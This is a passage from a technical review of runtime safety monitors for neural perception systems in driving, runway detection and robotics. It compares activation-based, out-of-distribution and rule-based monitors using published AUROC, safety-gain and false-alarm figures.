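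Activation monitors differ in what they count as an error. Earlier monitors for camera images predicted mean average precision, a general score for detection quality. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023), in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, found that processing the activations first reduced missed errors by 14 per cent on a large set of driving images. But a frame can score well on this measure even when the detector has missed a vehicle. Their later paper on lidar, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), counted a frame as an error if the detector missed even one object. An object counted as detected only if a predicted box closely overlapped the labelled one.

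They compared activations from three places in the detector: the grid that its first stage makes from the lidar points, a middle layer, and the last layer of the main network. They tested PointPillars, a common lidar detector, on the KITTI street recordings, and the newer CenterPoint on NuScenes, a larger set of drives. AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen frame with errors higher than a randomly chosen frame without them, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

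| Recordings and detector | Activations from | Missed errors | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, PointPillars | First stage | 25% | 22% | 0.842 |
| KITTI, PointPillars | Middle layer | 25% | 25% | 0.837 |
| KITTI, PointPillars | Last layer | 19% | 37% | 0.804 |
| NuScenes, CenterPoint | First stage | 10% | 21% | 0.920 |
| NuScenes, CenterPoint | Middle layer | 9% | 21% | 0.933 |
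| NuScenes, CenterPoint | Last layer | 14% | 29% | 0.892 |

The earlier layers did better on AUROC in both cases. Yatbaz and colleagues had expected this because lidar data are sparse, and the last layer may no longer contain enough detail about an object that only a few points hit. Early layers have a higher resolution, so their output takes longer to process. On a graphics processor, the monitor took 11.5 milliseconds with the first stage's output and about 2 with either of the others.

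*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) also tracks changes over time, because a pedestrian may disappear gradually behind a parked van, which a single frame does not show. Its error labels are also more closely tied to the hazard. A frame is labelled an error if CenterPoint misses a road user within 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. A detection counts if it has the right class and its centre is within 3 metres of the road user's actual centre.

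To limit computation, TRIM reduces each channel, the grid of activations from one learned filter, to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 384 channels from the early and middle parts of the detector, giving 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes these numbers for the current frame and the three before it, a span of 1.5 seconds, and calculates the probability of a missed object. This takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to collect and summarise the activations.

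On NuScenes, AUROC rose from 0.686 with a single frame to 0.704 with four. The gain is small, but the comparison was fair because the two versions differed only in the number of frames. TRIM's scores are much lower than the 0.93 from 2024. Both studies used CenterPoint on NuScenes, but they defined errors and summarized the activations differently, so their scores are not comparable.

In practice, a score of 0.704 means many false alarms. The test recordings last 50 minutes and contain 6,019 frames, of which 918 are errors. If the designer sets the threshold to catch 95 per cent of the errors, TRIM also flags 76 per cent of the frames without errors. That is about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, or more than one false alarm per second. Lowering the target to 80 per cent still leaves about 2,560 false alarms. A monitor that stopped the car at every alarm would be unusable. Yatbaz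 and colleagues present TRIM as a signal that needs little computation and supplements other evidence.

Yatbaz and colleagues also tried a simpler method, raising an alarm when CenterPoint's highest confidence score in a frame was low. It did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high score. If so, a trained monitor could achieve a fair AUROC by recognising crowded scenes, where a detector is more likely to miss something, without any information about the missed object. TRIM's output doesn't indicate which object the detector missed, so its AUROC can't show whether TRIM is only recognising crowded scenes.

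TRIM can also warn of errors in advance. In a version with more channels, predicting errors half a second ahead worked as well as detecting current ones. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that some of the predicted errors may already have begun when the warning was given and then continued.

### Choices that no safety analysis settles

An engineer can calculate the width of the factory robot's warning band from the reaction time and the brakes. Designers have no comparable calculation for an activation monitor's settings, so they choose them by experiment or convention.

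Henzinger and colleagues monitor layers close to the output because they assume that images of the same class produce similar activations there. Earlier layers worked better in the lidar results. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that the best choice depends on what the monitor should detect. They used a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and added several earlier layers to a monitor of the last hidden layer. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 for images very different from the training data, such as house numbers, but fell from 0.80 to 0.77 for images that resembled it. A hazard analysis might show which kind of image matters more, but it would not show which layer to monitor.

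Hashemi and colleagues set the threshold so that 90 per cent of correctly classified familiar images pass. *LoRA-BAM* (2025), a box monitor for language models, enlarges its boxes until 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, and describes this as a common way to set the threshold. Neither percentage is based on the hazards the system faces. If a car processes ten images a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means an alarm every two seconds on average. A designer can lower the rate by requiring several alarms in a row, but the car then travels further before it reacts. How much delay is acceptable depends on the stopping distance.

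**The number of clusters.** With one cluster per class, a box may include large regions where no training image fell. With one cluster per image, every box shrinks to a point, and almost any new image raises an alarm. To get a number between these extremes, Henzinger and colleagues used τ = 0.07 for most of their image sets. For traffic signs, which had too few training images per class, they used 0.3 and enlarged the boxes by 10 per cent. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of training images in the class, so 5,000 images give 70 clusters. Using more clusters improved their results on CIFAR-10 but made them slightly worse on CIFAR-100 for images resembling the training data, probably because each cluster then had too few images to give reliable bounds. Hashemi and colleagues found that clustering improved results when they treated neurons separately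 but worsened them when they used the Mahalanobis distance. Wu and colleagues offer a measure of how much empty space the boxes contain, which helps a designer compare settings, but they leave the choice of the best clustering method open.

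## Do learned monitors catch the errors that matter?

Only experiments can show how much protection a learned monitor gives, because no hazard analysis determines its settings. The results depend on what the researchers count as a correct alarm. In much of the literature, an alarm is correct if the image was unlike the training data, but what matters for safety is whether the network was wrong.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

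Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define both targets as sets. Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x and Ω(x) the true answer. The in-distribution domain D_ID contains every image drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope D_f contains every image on which this particular network is right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

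A perfect OOD detector raises an alarm for every image outside D_ID, and a perfect OMS detector raises one for every image outside D_f. They disagree whenever a familiar image defeats the network or the network copes with an unfamiliar one:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | Neither raises an alarm | Only the OMS detector raises an alarm |
| Unfamiliar image | Only the OOD detector raises an alarm | Both raise an alarm |

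Suppose a car's network gets 18 of 900 familiar images wrong and 30 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar images, including the 70 that the network got right, and would miss the 18 errors on familiar images, out of 48 errors in total.

D_ID also has no clear boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and finally 38 per cent. Nobody can say at which step the images left D_ID, but anyone with the labels can check which answers were wrong.

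The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector to measure how far the two targets differ in practice. They could do this because they knew which images they had added. They combined each of three standard image sets with nine kinds of unfamiliar data: three sets of new classes, three transformations such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors. With two networks for each combination, this made 54 scenarios. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors (median recall was below 0.93). Recall was even lower for transformations and attacks, and many of the alarms were needless.

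Even 0.93 is too favourable a figure, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. A test might have 10,000 familiar pictures, of which the network gets 7 per cent wrong, and 10,000 pictures of new classes, all of which it must get wrong. A perfect OOD detector would then catch 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93 per cent. With only 100 pictures of new classes, it would catch 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5 per cent. On a road where most images are of familiar kinds, most of the errors may also be on familiar images.

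Choosing a monitor by its OOD score can also lead to the wrong choice. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that *Outside the Box* had the highest recall of the network's errors, which its OOD results did not reveal. Activations depend on both the image and the network, so an unusual activation vector does not show which of them is at fault. Dario and colleagues therefore classify every monitor that reads activations as an OMS monitor, whatever its inventors called it, and judge it by how well it detects the network's errors.

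### What a monitor removes, leaves and costs

An error rate for the monitor does not show what happens to the vehicle. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start from the consequences of a prediction instead. Every later state of the vehicle and its surroundings receives a safety reward, which is very low for a collision, and a mission reward for progress. Adding up each kind of reward until the end of the journey gives a safety return R_S and a mission return R_M. Write f for the network alone, (f, m) for the network with its monitor, and f* for an imaginary network that is always right. Then:

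safety gain: SG = E[ R_S(f, m) − R_S(f) ]

residual hazard: RH = E[ R_S(f*) − R_S(f, m) ]

availability cost: AC = E[ R_M(f) − R_M(f, m) ]

E is the average over all situations in the operational design domain, weighted by their likelihood. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Safety gain can be negative. For example, if a monitor rejects a safe emergency landing place, a drone may have to open its parachute over a road.

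Nobody can calculate these returns exactly for real traffic, so researchers approximate them. The simplest approximation counts images:

- SG is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
- RH is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm.
- AC is the share on which the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

In the first worked example of missed errors and false alarms, the monitor flagged 15 of 20 errors and 49 of 980 right answers. As shares of all 1,000 answers, its safety gain (SG) is 1.5 per cent, its residual hazard is 0.5 per cent and its availability cost (AC) is 4.9 per cent. The share of alarms that are justified is SG / (SG + AC), which here is 15 in 64.

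A monitor that raises alarms at random gives a baseline for that share. Random alarms are justified as often as the network is wrong, so a monitor provides information only if its alarms are justified more often than that. In one of Guerin and colleagues' examples, the network was wrong on 32.5 per cent of a set of small pictures, some with altered brightness. A monitor that read the network's activations had a safety gain of 7.4 per cent and an availability cost of 15.4 per cent, so 32.5 per cent of its alarms were justified, no better than chance. A monitor that used features from a separate network reached 38 per cent.

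Counting images treats all errors as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. The count can also make a monitor look too good. In one driving simulation, the loss of availability was 6.5 per cent when measured by image but 80 per cent when measured by lost driving time.

### Near-chance results on a small network

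In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on the traffic-sign LeNet, one each for the network's input, activations and output. ALOOC tries to reconstruct the input picture from what it learned in training and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. *Outside the Box* reads the activations. ODIN rescales the output class scores and raises an alarm if the highest one is low.

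The researchers ran these monitors on 79 test sets with new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, adversarial attacks and shifts such as snow or fog. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of images the monitor correctly and wrongly let pass. A score of 1 means the monitor is always right, 0 means it is no better than chance, and −1 means it is always wrong.

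The scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 for new classes and from −0.23 to 0.19 for adversarial attacks. Some scores were higher, but not consistently. ALOOC scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, and the three did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

They also applied the coefficient to the whole system's decisions on familiar images. For German traffic signs, the network alone scored 0.96. Adding a monitor lowered the score to 0.64 with *Outside the Box*, 0.51 with ALOOC and 0.50 with ODIN. The network is so often right on these signs that a monitor has few errors to catch and many correct answers it could wrongly reject. On CIFAR-10, where the network alone scored 0.74, the monitors lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.64.

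These results probably understate how well learned monitors work. The version of *Outside the Box* in the benchmark compressed the activations to two dimensions before drawing its boxes, which discards most of the information in a layer of 128 neurons. ODIN's threshold also looks wrong. Ferreira and colleagues set it to the lowest score ODIN gave on the training data, which should let nearly every familiar sign pass. Yet in two of the three tests with new classes, ODIN rejected at least 99 per cent of the familiar signs.

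### Three monitors for a runway

Dario and colleagues ran a test closer to a real system. Their network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, learned to find runways from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 airport runways. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. A box of the right size shifted sideways by 18 per cent of its width counts as wrong, so some of these errors are mild.

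They placed three monitors in a row:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a "landing cone". The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees to either side, and its roll, pitch and yaw must also be within fixed limits.
- The OOD monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
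- The OMS monitor draws boxes around activations from the last layer, using only correct detections.

The ODD monitor is a readable rule of the kind safety engineers prefer. In an aircraft, its inputs would come from satellite positioning and inertial sensors. It cannot show whether the network has found the runway, and neither can the geometric conditions on runway images. The full ODD also requires clear daylight, but this monitor did not check for it because the image data contained no weather information.

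The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column follows from the others:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

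Together the monitors removed 9.7 of the 20.2 points of hazard, almost half. Since the gain is not far below the sum of the three separate gains, Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary. But the monitors also rejected 31.1 per cent of all images although the network was right on them. The share of justified alarms was therefore:

9.7 / (9.7 + 31.1) = 0.24

The three monitors raised alarms on about 900 images and caught about 215 errors, so about one alarm in four was justified. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 182 errors, or about one in five.

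Together, the monitors removed half of the hazard, but the network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent of all images. The OMS monitor alone brought the figure down to 18.1 per cent while rejecting only about a quarter as many images. It was also the only one of the three that clearly beat chance. The ODD monitor caught about 102 errors, compared with 92 expected from random alarms, and the OOD monitor caught about 91, compared with 85, but luck could explain both differences.

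This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor. The system is not supposed to operate outside the landing cone, so an alarm there is correct by design even if the network finds the runway. An aircraft on a normal approach should also be inside the cone most of the time, so the monitor would reduce availability less in service than in this test. Neither point justifies the OOD monitor's alarms on ordinary images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for a safety-critical system.

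### The same test with damaged images

In a second experiment, they damaged all 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The ODD monitor could not react, since the aircraft's position stayed the same. These are five of the fifteen results, again in percentages:

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | OMS: safety gain | OMS: availability cost |
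|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight defocus | 24.6 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Slight fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Strong brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Medium noise | 60.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 3.7 | 14.6 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

In five of the fifteen cases, the OOD monitor's safety gain and availability cost add up to 100 per cent, which means that it rejected every image. These cases are strong brightness, medium and strong noise, and medium and strong defocus. The monitor left no residual hazard in them, but an alarm that is always on would have achieved the same result. In two more cases, the monitor came within two percentage points of rejecting everything.

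When the monitor accepted some images, its alarms did not pick out the network's errors. With slight defocus, the network was wrong on 25 per cent of all images and on 21 per cent of those the monitor rejected. The monitor did not beat random alarms by more than about one percentage point in any of the fifteen cases. Dario and colleagues defend the high rejection rate as a precaution, because such corruptions are rare and an OOD monitor is meant to reject abnormal images. That is reasonable for strong noise, where the network is nearly always wrong, but harder to accept for slight fog, where the monitor rejected 40 per cent of the images while the network was right on three quarters of them.

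The OMS monitor has the opposite problem. With strong noise it caught only 4.7 of 81.6 points of hazard, or 6 per cent of the network's errors, yet it rejected 46 per cent of the network's right answers. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on damaged images to its dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network disturbs the monitor too. A more specific reason is probably that the monitor examines only the activations that belong to each runway the network reports. If noise hides the runway completely, the network reports nothing, so the monitor has no activations to examine and raises no alarm. When the network does find the runway, the noise pushes many of the activations out of their boxes. This would explain why the monitor rejected right answers so much more often than wrong ones.

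### Would better thresholds help?

People who work on learned monitors can fairly object to this evidence because the LeNet is an old design, the runway network is very small, the monitors are simple, and nobody had tuned the thresholds for the hazards in the test. Several newer studies let us check these objections.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tuned the thresholds of 24 monitors (four methods, each on six networks) on four different mixtures of images and tested them against nine threats, such as new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. The best mixture combined familiar images with examples of the threat the monitor would later face. If the designer did not know the threat, tuning on familiar images alone worked better than adding a collection of other threats, because mixing very different images made right and wrong answers harder to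 separate.

In this study, tuning gave a better balance than the usual convention of accepting 95 per cent of the network's right answers. But tuning helps most when the designer already knows the threat, and Dang and colleagues note that the designer would then normally add examples of it to the network's training data.

The measure used for tuning can also go badly wrong. A common choice is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are justified:

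F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of 864 runs, tuning for F1 produced a monitor that rejected every test image. Such a monitor can have a high F1 when the network is often wrong. If the network is wrong on 90 per cent of the tuning images, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. Dang and colleagues avoided this by using the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct answers the monitor accepts, which is zero if it rejects everything.

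If a monitor's score ranks wrong answers no higher than right ones, no choice of threshold will make it useful. AUROC measures this ranking without depending on a threshold, so it is the better test of whether a monitor could be useful.

### Would larger networks and cleverer scores help?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested much newer networks and argue that the problem lies in the approach. A network learns only the features it needs to separate its training classes. The researchers trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed a feature that separates dogs from cats, so the activations for the two animals overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

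Monitors that use the class scores fail for a different reason. They measure how uncertain the network's classification is, but a familiar photo that shows several objects also makes the classification uncertain, while an unfamiliar texture may still produce a confident one. The study tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, these monitors missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

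To find out how much a better monitor could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gives it information no real monitor has. Even with the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on a difficult test. The shortfall shrank very slowly as networks grew. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, but they have shown this only for a linear classifier. Existing methods did worse, largely because the features that will distinguish the unfamiliar images cannot be known in advance.

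This is strong evidence against using such monitors to detect unfamiliar images, but it does not settle whether they detect errors, which matters more here. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that methods based on activations are consistently worse at detecting errors than the network's highest class score. That score is misleading as a probability, but it is still useful for ranking answers from doubtful to reliable. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise notes that careful evaluations rarely found elaborate scores to be better at detecting errors.

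Shin and Kim's explanation is that most activation monitors measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, information the output layer has already turned into the class scores. To find information the scores lack, they remove the 512 directions in which the activations vary most and keep the rest. Their monitor, CANARY, measures how far this remainder is from the remainders of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, then combines that distance with the highest class score.

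In tests on 385 combinations of a network and a change in the images, CANARY matched or improved on the class score alone in 382, and the losses in the other three were negligible. But the gains were small. For two versions of the same network, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, with the larger gain for the version whose class score was less reliable.

Another option is to keep two scores and accept an answer only if it passes both thresholds. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses one score for unfamiliar images and another for likely errors. In experiments on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, the combination was clearly more reliable than a single score. But the score for unfamiliar images helped mainly when those images were very different from the training data, and only marginally when they were similar. Some of the reported advantage also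 comes from using the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images, whereas a designer has to choose them beforehand.

### Training a monitor on the detector's own misses

The newer studies described so far all concern classifiers. A classifier always gives an answer that a monitor can score, but an object detector gives none for a pedestrian it misses. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), even the standard benchmark for testing object detectors on unfamiliar objects does not penalise a detector for ignoring those objects.

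Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested this case in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* with a large version of YOLOv8, a more recent detector than the one in the runway test. They labelled a photo "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person. Three OOD methods, fitted on the activations from safe photos, had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543 on familiar kinds of photo, so they were close to guessing at any threshold with this newer network too.

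Their own monitor learned from labelled examples of the detector's misses and uses DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. A small network converts the detector's activations into one list of 64 numbers and DINO's description of the photo into another. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm if the angle between them is too large. Its AUROC was 0.929.

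The researchers set the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in all photos and 84.5 per cent of those in the photos that the monitor accepted. In the photos that the out-of-distribution (OOD) methods accepted, it found at most 65.5 per cent.

This is by far the most encouraging result, and it suggests that learning from the right errors matters more than the choice of activation statistics. A monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO reached 69.1 per cent, so the detector's activations contain useful information about its misses. However, the test photos contain four people on average, and a single miss makes a photo count as unsafe, so the monitor may partly be recognising crowds, as TRIM may have done with lidar. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image.

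The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold unchanged for these, as a designer who cannot foresee the conditions would have to. Averaged over six kinds, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the share of people the detector found rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. In bad weather, the most relevant of these for a car, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

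## Can readable rules be written over outputs or learned concepts?

An engineer can write readable rules about an object detector's outputs because they are boxes, classes and positions, which already have clear meanings. The neurons inside the network have no predefined meanings, so some researchers try to attach words to their activations, so that a rule can refer to an arm or an obstacle instead of neuron 57.

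### Rules over the list of objects

The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues sorts an object detector's errors into four kinds: missed objects, reports of objects that aren't there, wrong classes and boxes of the wrong size. In operation, a monitor has no ground truth to compare the output with, so it has to rely on indirect signs of error. Besides signs from a second sensor and the network's activations, the tutorial lists conflicts with domain knowledge, such as the laws of motion, and inconsistency over time.

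Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turn such signs into short programs. A model assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, with 0 meaning no objection. The ideas came from errors that developers kept seeing. For example, a detector trained on still photos may find a car in one video frame, lose it in the next and find it again. For vehicles, the researchers wrote four assertions:

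- flicker: an object must not vanish and return within a set time
- appear: an object must not show up only briefly
- multibox: three vehicle boxes must not overlap heavily
- agree: every box from the lidar detector must overlap a box from the camera detector

None of the assertions took more than 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues drew 50 alarms at random for each assertion and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong. The output was wrong for 96 per cent of the flicker alarms, 88 per cent of the appear alarms, 100 per cent of the multibox alarms and 98 per cent of the agree alarms. Some of the errors were in boxes with a confidence above the 94th percentile, where a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed them. In the runway test, only about one alarm in four was justified.

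These percentages do not measure how many of the detector's errors raised no alarm. A justified alarm also does not mean that anyone was in danger, since three boxes around one parked car are wrong but harmless. The assertions may be more useful for improving the detector. Kang and colleagues filled in missing boxes from neighbouring frames and retrained a detector on 1,000 frames, most of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Its mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels.

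Such rules need limits, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) take from the training labels in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*. They divide the image into regions and record, for each class, which regions an object passed through in consecutive frames and how large its box was. Suppose the labelled cars that moved from region 3 to region 6 had sizes between 2.7 and 2.8 in region 3 and between 2.9 and 3 in region 6. If a detected car makes the same move but has a size of 3.2 in region 6, the monitor raises an alarm for abnormal size. A second monitor tracks objects without using their class and raises an alarm if an object's detected class changes from car to van. On the KITTI street recordings, the two monitors filtered out problematic detections with a success rate of 84 per cent, at about 20 images a second.

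Anyone can read an entry such as "no pedestrian in region 1", but its only basis is that the training recordings never showed one there. A real pedestrian on a motorway is unusual in the same way, so a monitor could flag a correct detection. Chen and colleagues describe their monitors as filters for potentially erroneous detections. The response to an alarm matters as much as the rule, because a car that deleted every flagged detection would keep driving towards the real pedestrian.

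More generally, Ferreira and colleagues say that methods that build domain knowledge into a model need experts to design them anew for each application and seem to produce more false alarms.

### One rule in words and in logic

Temporal logic is a notation for conditions that involve time. The usual versions follow a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance, whereas a detector's output contains a different number of objects in each frame. Newer versions can therefore express "for every object in this frame" and compare an object with itself in an earlier frame. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that checks such rules while the system runs. One of their rules is that any object detected with high confidence, away from the edges of the image, must also have been there in the previous frame with fairly high confidence. In slightly simplified notation:

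always ∀x: (P(x) > 0.8 ∧ inside(x)) → previously ∃y: (y = x ∧ P(y) > 0.7)

P(x) is the detector's confidence in object x. "Inside" means away from the edges, where objects enter and leave the picture. The condition y = x means that the tracker, which links detections across frames, has given x and y the same identity.

Suppose three pedestrians are standing in the road, well away from the edges of the image, and the camera takes ten frames a second:

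| Frame | Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Pedestrian C | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | not detected | no earlier frame |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 | not detected | holds |
| 3 | not detected | not detected | not detected | holds |
| 4 | 0.86 | not detected | not detected | broken by A |
| 5 | 0.91 | not detected | not detected | holds |

In frame 3 the list is empty, so the rule has no object to check. The alarm comes in frame 4, when the detector has found A again. B never triggers it. An engineer can add the reverse rule, that a confidently detected object must also be in the next frame. A and B both break this rule as soon as frame 3 arrives. But it also raises an alarm when someone walks behind a parked van, just as the original rule does when someone steps out from behind one.

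Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool in a driving simulator, with scenes such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset. Checking the rule took 7 microseconds with two objects in view and about half a millisecond with ten, which is fast enough for use in a car. They did not measure how many detection errors the rule catches.

In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which can also express how regions overlap in two or three dimensions. One motive was the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, in which the software kept changing the class it assigned to the pedestrian its sensors had detected. They require that a new object receive a class within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a short KITTI sequence, a detector broke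 this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame. The requirement can be relaxed, for instance by requiring the right class in only four frames out of five.

A readable rule can still contain an arbitrary number. Another requirement from Hekmatnejad and colleagues is that the confidence in an object must not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops. An object with confidences of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 satisfies this if we compare later frames with the first, but breaks it if we compare the third with the second. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call the formula too strict and suggest applying it only to newly detected objects. Their tool checks recordings after the drive, when a false alarm does little harm. It also found inconsistent labels in public driving data.

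### The pedestrian who is never on the list

Neither the rule nor its mirror image flags the failure to detect pedestrian C. Both begin with "for every detected object", so they are true of an empty list, and a detector that never reported anything would satisfy them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that "Object detector always detects objects." They do this to keep their formulas short and say that more complex formulas can do without the assumption, but a formula that refers only to the list of detected objects cannot refer to a person who was never on it.

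Comparing the list with another source can help. The logic can express that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point, which would expose some ghosts. The reverse rule, that every upright cluster of lidar points must have a box, would expose missed objects. Perception Simplex uses this reverse check, which is again redundant observation. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly added a second vision network because a detector's internal features can look normal while it is missing a person.

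Consistency rules are also best at catching errors that the rest of the software can often tolerate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more, so a one-frame gap is harmless. The mirror-image rule would catch the dangerous gap at its first frame, but only if the detector had already found the car.

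### When the network outputs only a path

Some driving networks are end-to-end, turning images directly into a planned path or steering command. Without a list of objects, a monitor cannot check for objects that flicker or change class, or apply a rule that begins "for every pedestrian". A network may plan a path straight ahead at 50 kilometres per hour because the road is empty, because it has overlooked a pedestrian, or because it has detected her and wrongly expects her to wait.

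A monitor can still check whether the path stays within the speed limit and the limits of the car's grip on the road, and whether it runs into anything the lidar detects. It can no longer check rules that depend on what the objects are. Engineers can also train the network to output a list of objects, but the path may not depend on that list, so a correct list is weak evidence that the path is safe.

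Robot arms raise the same problem. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule about a gripper "holding" an object requires an extra classifier or detector unless the system itself reports whether the gripper is holding it. Each extra module adds its own errors, and a new concept such as "dropping" may need another module.

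Vision-language-action models offer a partial replacement, because some of them write out their reasoning before they output a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines monitors that compare the reasoning with the path. If the text mentions slowing down for a pedestrian but the path keeps the same speed, the mismatch indicates an error. One monitor applies fixed rules to the path, while others use a language model to judge, which is difficult in the tenth of a second between plans. But a model that has missed the pedestrian may write that the road is clear and then drive on, so its text and path agree even though the path is unsafe. *Drive the Thoughts* therefore uses separate human labels for consistency and safety, and tests how well an inconsistency predicts an unsafe path.

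### Attaching words to activations

The network's activations may contain evidence of Pedestrian C even though she is missing from its output. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) look for such evidence with the rule "Limbs usually belong to a person". The detector has no output for limbs, so for each concept, such as "arm" or "eye", they attach a small model to one of its layers and leave the detector unchanged. The small model computes a weighted sum of the activations at each position in the image and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space and are learned from images in which people have labelled where the concept appears.

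The monitor then checks at each position whether a body part has a detected person nearby. Since the scores are graded, Schwalbe and colleagues use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one version, the truth of "if a, then b" is:

min(1, 1 − a + b)

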